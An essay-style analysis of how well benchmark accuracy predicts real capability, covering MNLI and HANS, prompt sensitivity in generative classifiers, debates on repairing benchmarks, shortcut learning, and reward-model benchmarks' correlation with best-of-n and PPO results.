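Most of these checks already have answers for BERT's fine-tuning runs on MNLI. The models are too similar for MNLI accuracy to predict even their scores on MNLI's other genres. Noise also matters, but mainly in MNLI accuracy. HANS has narrow templates, but its labels seem sound. Very few MNLI pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. The weak correlation across seeds has so many sufficient causes that it adds little to the case against MNLI.

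A benchmark that rarely tests a capability is still representative if the capability is equally rare in the text a classifier will handle, and the capability should then have little effect on accuracy. But if the capability is common there, the benchmark has poor content validity. It is hard to say which is true for NLI because, as Bowman and Dahl point out, tasks that need two related texts often have no natural distribution to copy. People don't produce premises and hypotheses in daily life, so there is no natural rate at which the premise "The actor paid the doctor" should appear with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

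A few extra examples could change the correlation. Suppose 2% of the development set, about 200 pairs, contradicted the lexical overlap heuristic. Over the hundred BERT runs, scores on such pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with about 0.26 for MNLI accuracy. Even if performance on these pairs were unrelated to performance on the rest, overall accuracy would correlate with performance on these pairs at about 0.7. Accuracy would then look like a good predictor of the capability for the same 100 models.

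Inoculation can help distinguish a gap in the training data from a flaw in the behavioural test, but it can't show whether the task needs the capability. For example, a company that never needs a neutral label may reasonably ignore BERT's failures on CheckList's neutral sentences.

Another possible cause is wrong labels in the training data, which Sanyal and colleagues found can reverse the correlation. Retraining the same models on a carefully relabelled subset would test this. If the correlation became positive, the training labels would be the cause, and neither test would need replacing.

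A generative model's accuracy can also depend on the prompt and the scoring rule. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-following models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on SST-2 and on AG News, a dataset for classifying news by topic. Moving the instruction away from the sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 to 47.1 points in all ten combinations of model and dataset, even though the sentences and correct labels stayed the same.

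The change also altered the models' ranking. On SST-2, Gemma-3-4B fell from first place (92.3%) to fourth (48.8%). The rank correlation between the two prompt layouts, calculated here from the published scores, is 0.2 on SST-2 and 0.7 on AG News. Five models are too few for precise estimates, but a benchmark whose rankings correlate this weakly between prompt layouts can't be expected to correlate strongly with a behavioural test.

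Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a scoring error in their own software. When they asked models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 70.5–89.7% to 9.8–19.8%. The scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, and often missed it. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Conventional fine-tuned classifiers avoid both problems because they take no instructions and output a label directly.

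### Repairing the benchmark or narrowing the claim

Bowman and Dahl accept that benchmarks for language understanding are broken, but they want to repair held-out tests instead of abandoning them. They require a benchmark to be valid, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect differences that matter, and discourage harmful social biases.

They are particularly critical of adversarial filtering, which builds a test from examples that an existing model gets wrong. This can reward a new model for being different instead of better. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of examples, but never on the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate. Filtering also removes examples of skills the first model already has, so the test can't show whether a new model lacks them.

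Reliable labels are hard to obtain because people sometimes disagree for good reasons, such as over whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of examples across several NLI datasets were significantly ambiguous. A model can learn which answer annotators usually choose in such cases and outscore individual people without understanding the sentences better. The proposed remedies are to discard ambiguous examples, accept several answers, or ask models to predict how annotators' answers divide.

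As models improve, it takes a larger test set to tell them apart. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%, but detecting the smaller gain takes far more examples. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at about a hundredfold, which holds if the models being compared disagree equally often in both cases. If disagreements become rarer along with errors, the increase is closer to tenfold. Bowman and Dahl also estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

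To improve validity, they suggest letting experts add examples to a crowd-written test where they see gaps, as Gardner and colleagues did with contrast sets. Another option is to guide crowd workers while they write. Measures such as bonuses for avoiding overused words improved the quality of OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset. The calculation for lexical overlap suggests that small additions could make a test much better at measuring a single capability. Covering many capabilities would take many more examples, and someone would still have to decide which capabilities to include.

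Raji and colleagues doubt that any such repair could support claims about general ability. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world, and argue that adding rooms wouldn't make it complete. They think benchmarks should measure specific tasks in a stated context. For broader questions about what a model can do, they recommend test suites such as CheckList, error analysis, separate results for different groups of people, and experiments that remove parts of a system.

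The two papers disagree less about classifiers built for a specific task. Someone who wants to filter abusive comments on a particular site can have people carefully label a random sample of its comments, and use behavioural tests for rare cases where mistakes would be serious. Held-out accuracy is then a valid measure of average performance on that site. The papers disagree mostly about benchmarks meant to measure general understanding, and Raji and colleagues seem right that no list of added examples could show that a benchmark does this. But the test suites they prefer have the same problem with coverage, because someone must choose which capabilities to test.

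Many benchmark creators still offer little evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Present evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
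| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The figures are approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two people read. They also show only whether a paper offered evidence, not how good it was. About two-thirds of the papers didn't compare their results with those from similar benchmarks, which is the obvious way to check convergent validity.

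Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a complex ability separately and controlling for skills that a test requires but isn't meant to measure. GSM8K, for example, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. They suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scorer then evaluates, so that a slip in arithmetic doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about logical reasoning need more support. Similarly, accuracy on MNLI is good evidence of how well a model labels crowd-written sentence pairs, but much weaker evidence of how well it handles inference in general.

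### When a strong correlation is the warning

A strong correlation can be a bad sign too, if the second test is supposed to reveal shortcuts. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) illustrates this with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that merely detects the tube will do well on held-out images from the same collection, and on images from another hospital if they show tubes just as often. Accuracy at the two hospitals could then correlate almost perfectly, but the second test would not show whether a model can diagnose an untreated patient.

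Salaudeen and colleagues call such a test misspecified. They recommend choosing datasets where the usual positive correlation between the two accuracies disappears, and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the shortcut. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers also found misleading correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites, so the problem isn't confined to images.

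Ordinary out-of-distribution tests can't show whether a model relies on certain cues if the new data contains the same ones. In GLUE-X, for example, MNLI accuracy predicted performance on the other NLI datasets almost perfectly, but the hypotheses in those datasets may contain the same cues as MNLI's. One way to check is to run a hypothesis-only classifier on the new data. If it does well, a normal model could be using the same cues.

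However, the recommendation has two weaknesses. The absence of a correlation with accuracy is not enough to show that a test exposes shortcuts, because a test with random labels or a lot of noise would also show none. And a test that does expose shortcuts can still correlate strongly with accuracy if better models rely on them less. HANS scores correlated strongly with accuracy across Tu and colleagues' small set of models, probably because better pre-training raised both.

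Averages can also hide the problem within a single test. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's computer science department, gives an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, who searched for subsets with negative correlations. Chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity. A behavioural test for one of these conditions could therefore correlate negatively with overall accuracy and still be valid.

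### Reward models as a test of predictive validity

Reward models are a rare case where a classifier's accuracy can be compared with the results of using it. A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score answers to a prompt, usually on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Its accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Developers use its scores to improve another language model, called the policy.

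Reward models are commonly used to get better answers from a policy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects one, with no further training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the policy's weights so that its answers score higher. If accuracy has predictive validity, a more accurate reward model should lead to better answers in both cases.

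Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They reversed a different share of the training labels for each. One reward model at a time then played the part of the true judge of quality, and the other nine were imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they calculated

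share of possible gain = (score with substitute − starting score) / (score with judge − starting score)

If the policy's score from the judge is 2 at the start, 3 after it is optimised for the substitute, and 4 after it is optimised for the judge itself, the share is 0.5.

The table shows how this outcome correlated with the substitute's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs.

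| Use of the reward model | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Ignoring ties, the Kendall values mean that the more accurate of two reward models also gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which seems harsh. But the conditions favoured accuracy. The reward models differed by design in how corrupted their training data were, the accuracy test used the same prompts as the policies, and another reward model, rather than a person, judged the results. However, Wen and colleagues removed PPO's usual penalty for moving far from the original policy, which may have made its outcome harder to predict.

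Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase some of the prompts in the accuracy test without changing their meaning. The more prompts it rephrased, the lower the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results. The correlation with best-of-n results was less affected. Accuracy therefore seems to predict PPO results partly because the test uses the exact prompts that the policy will face.

The study also allows a check of convergent and discriminant validity, because it reports separate results for ordinary chat, harder chat, code, mathematics and safety. Accuracy in one category should predict policy quality in that category better than in others. Averaging the published rank correlations gives:

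| Use of the reward model | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A reward model's accuracy in a category gives some specific information about results in that category with best-of-n, but almost none with PPO. Accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics, while accuracy on safety correlated with those same results at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. A developer who picked a reward model for its mathematics score might therefore gain little in mathematics.

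Accuracy would determine the outcome if a reward model's errors were plain random noise. Suppose its score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Let d be the share of any gain in score that is a real gain in quality. Wen and colleagues work out the relation between accuracy and d numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

d = sin²[π × (accuracy − ½)]

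An accuracy of 60% gives d = 0.10, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. Selecting answers more aggressively would yield smaller gains than the scores imply, but it would never make the answers worse on average.

The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. With one reward model as judge, quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection became more aggressive, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes. Some of these were about as accurate as those in the first case, so their errors can't have been simple noise. They probably consistently scored some types of answer too high. Such answers may be too rare in a benchmark to affect accuracy much, but optimisation makes them common. MNLI accuracy can miss a capability for the same reason, but optimising against a reward model also makes its mistakes more common.

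Better measurement somewhat strengthens the correlation between accuracy and the outcome. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised it from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more informative for best-of-n, while pairs of a very good and a middling answer were more informative for PPO, which pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers.

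Later benchmarks report stronger relations, at least for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared 113 reward models and found that its scores strongly predicted best-of-n results. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models, which an accuracy score doesn't show. The paper cites work by Razin and colleagues on another factor that accuracy doesn't measure, the spread of a reward model's scores for a policy's answers. Two reward models can rank every pair identically and still differ in this spread.

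*Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.981 between its scores and success on 100 web-browsing tasks. The correlation is based on only five reward models, so its 95% Fisher interval runs from 0.73 to nearly 1. The models range from the small Phi-3.5-vision to GPT-4o, and such a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The result supports choosing GPT-4o over a much smaller model, but it helps little in choosing between two models of similar ability.

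More specific tests may better predict specific outcomes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models account for individual users' preferences, and reports that it correlates significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes a "hard accuracy" score for preferring substance over style, which is close to a behavioural test in purpose. Reward models that scored higher on it tended to produce policies whose ratings fell less when evaluators controlled for length and formatting, so the score predicted the fault it was designed to find.
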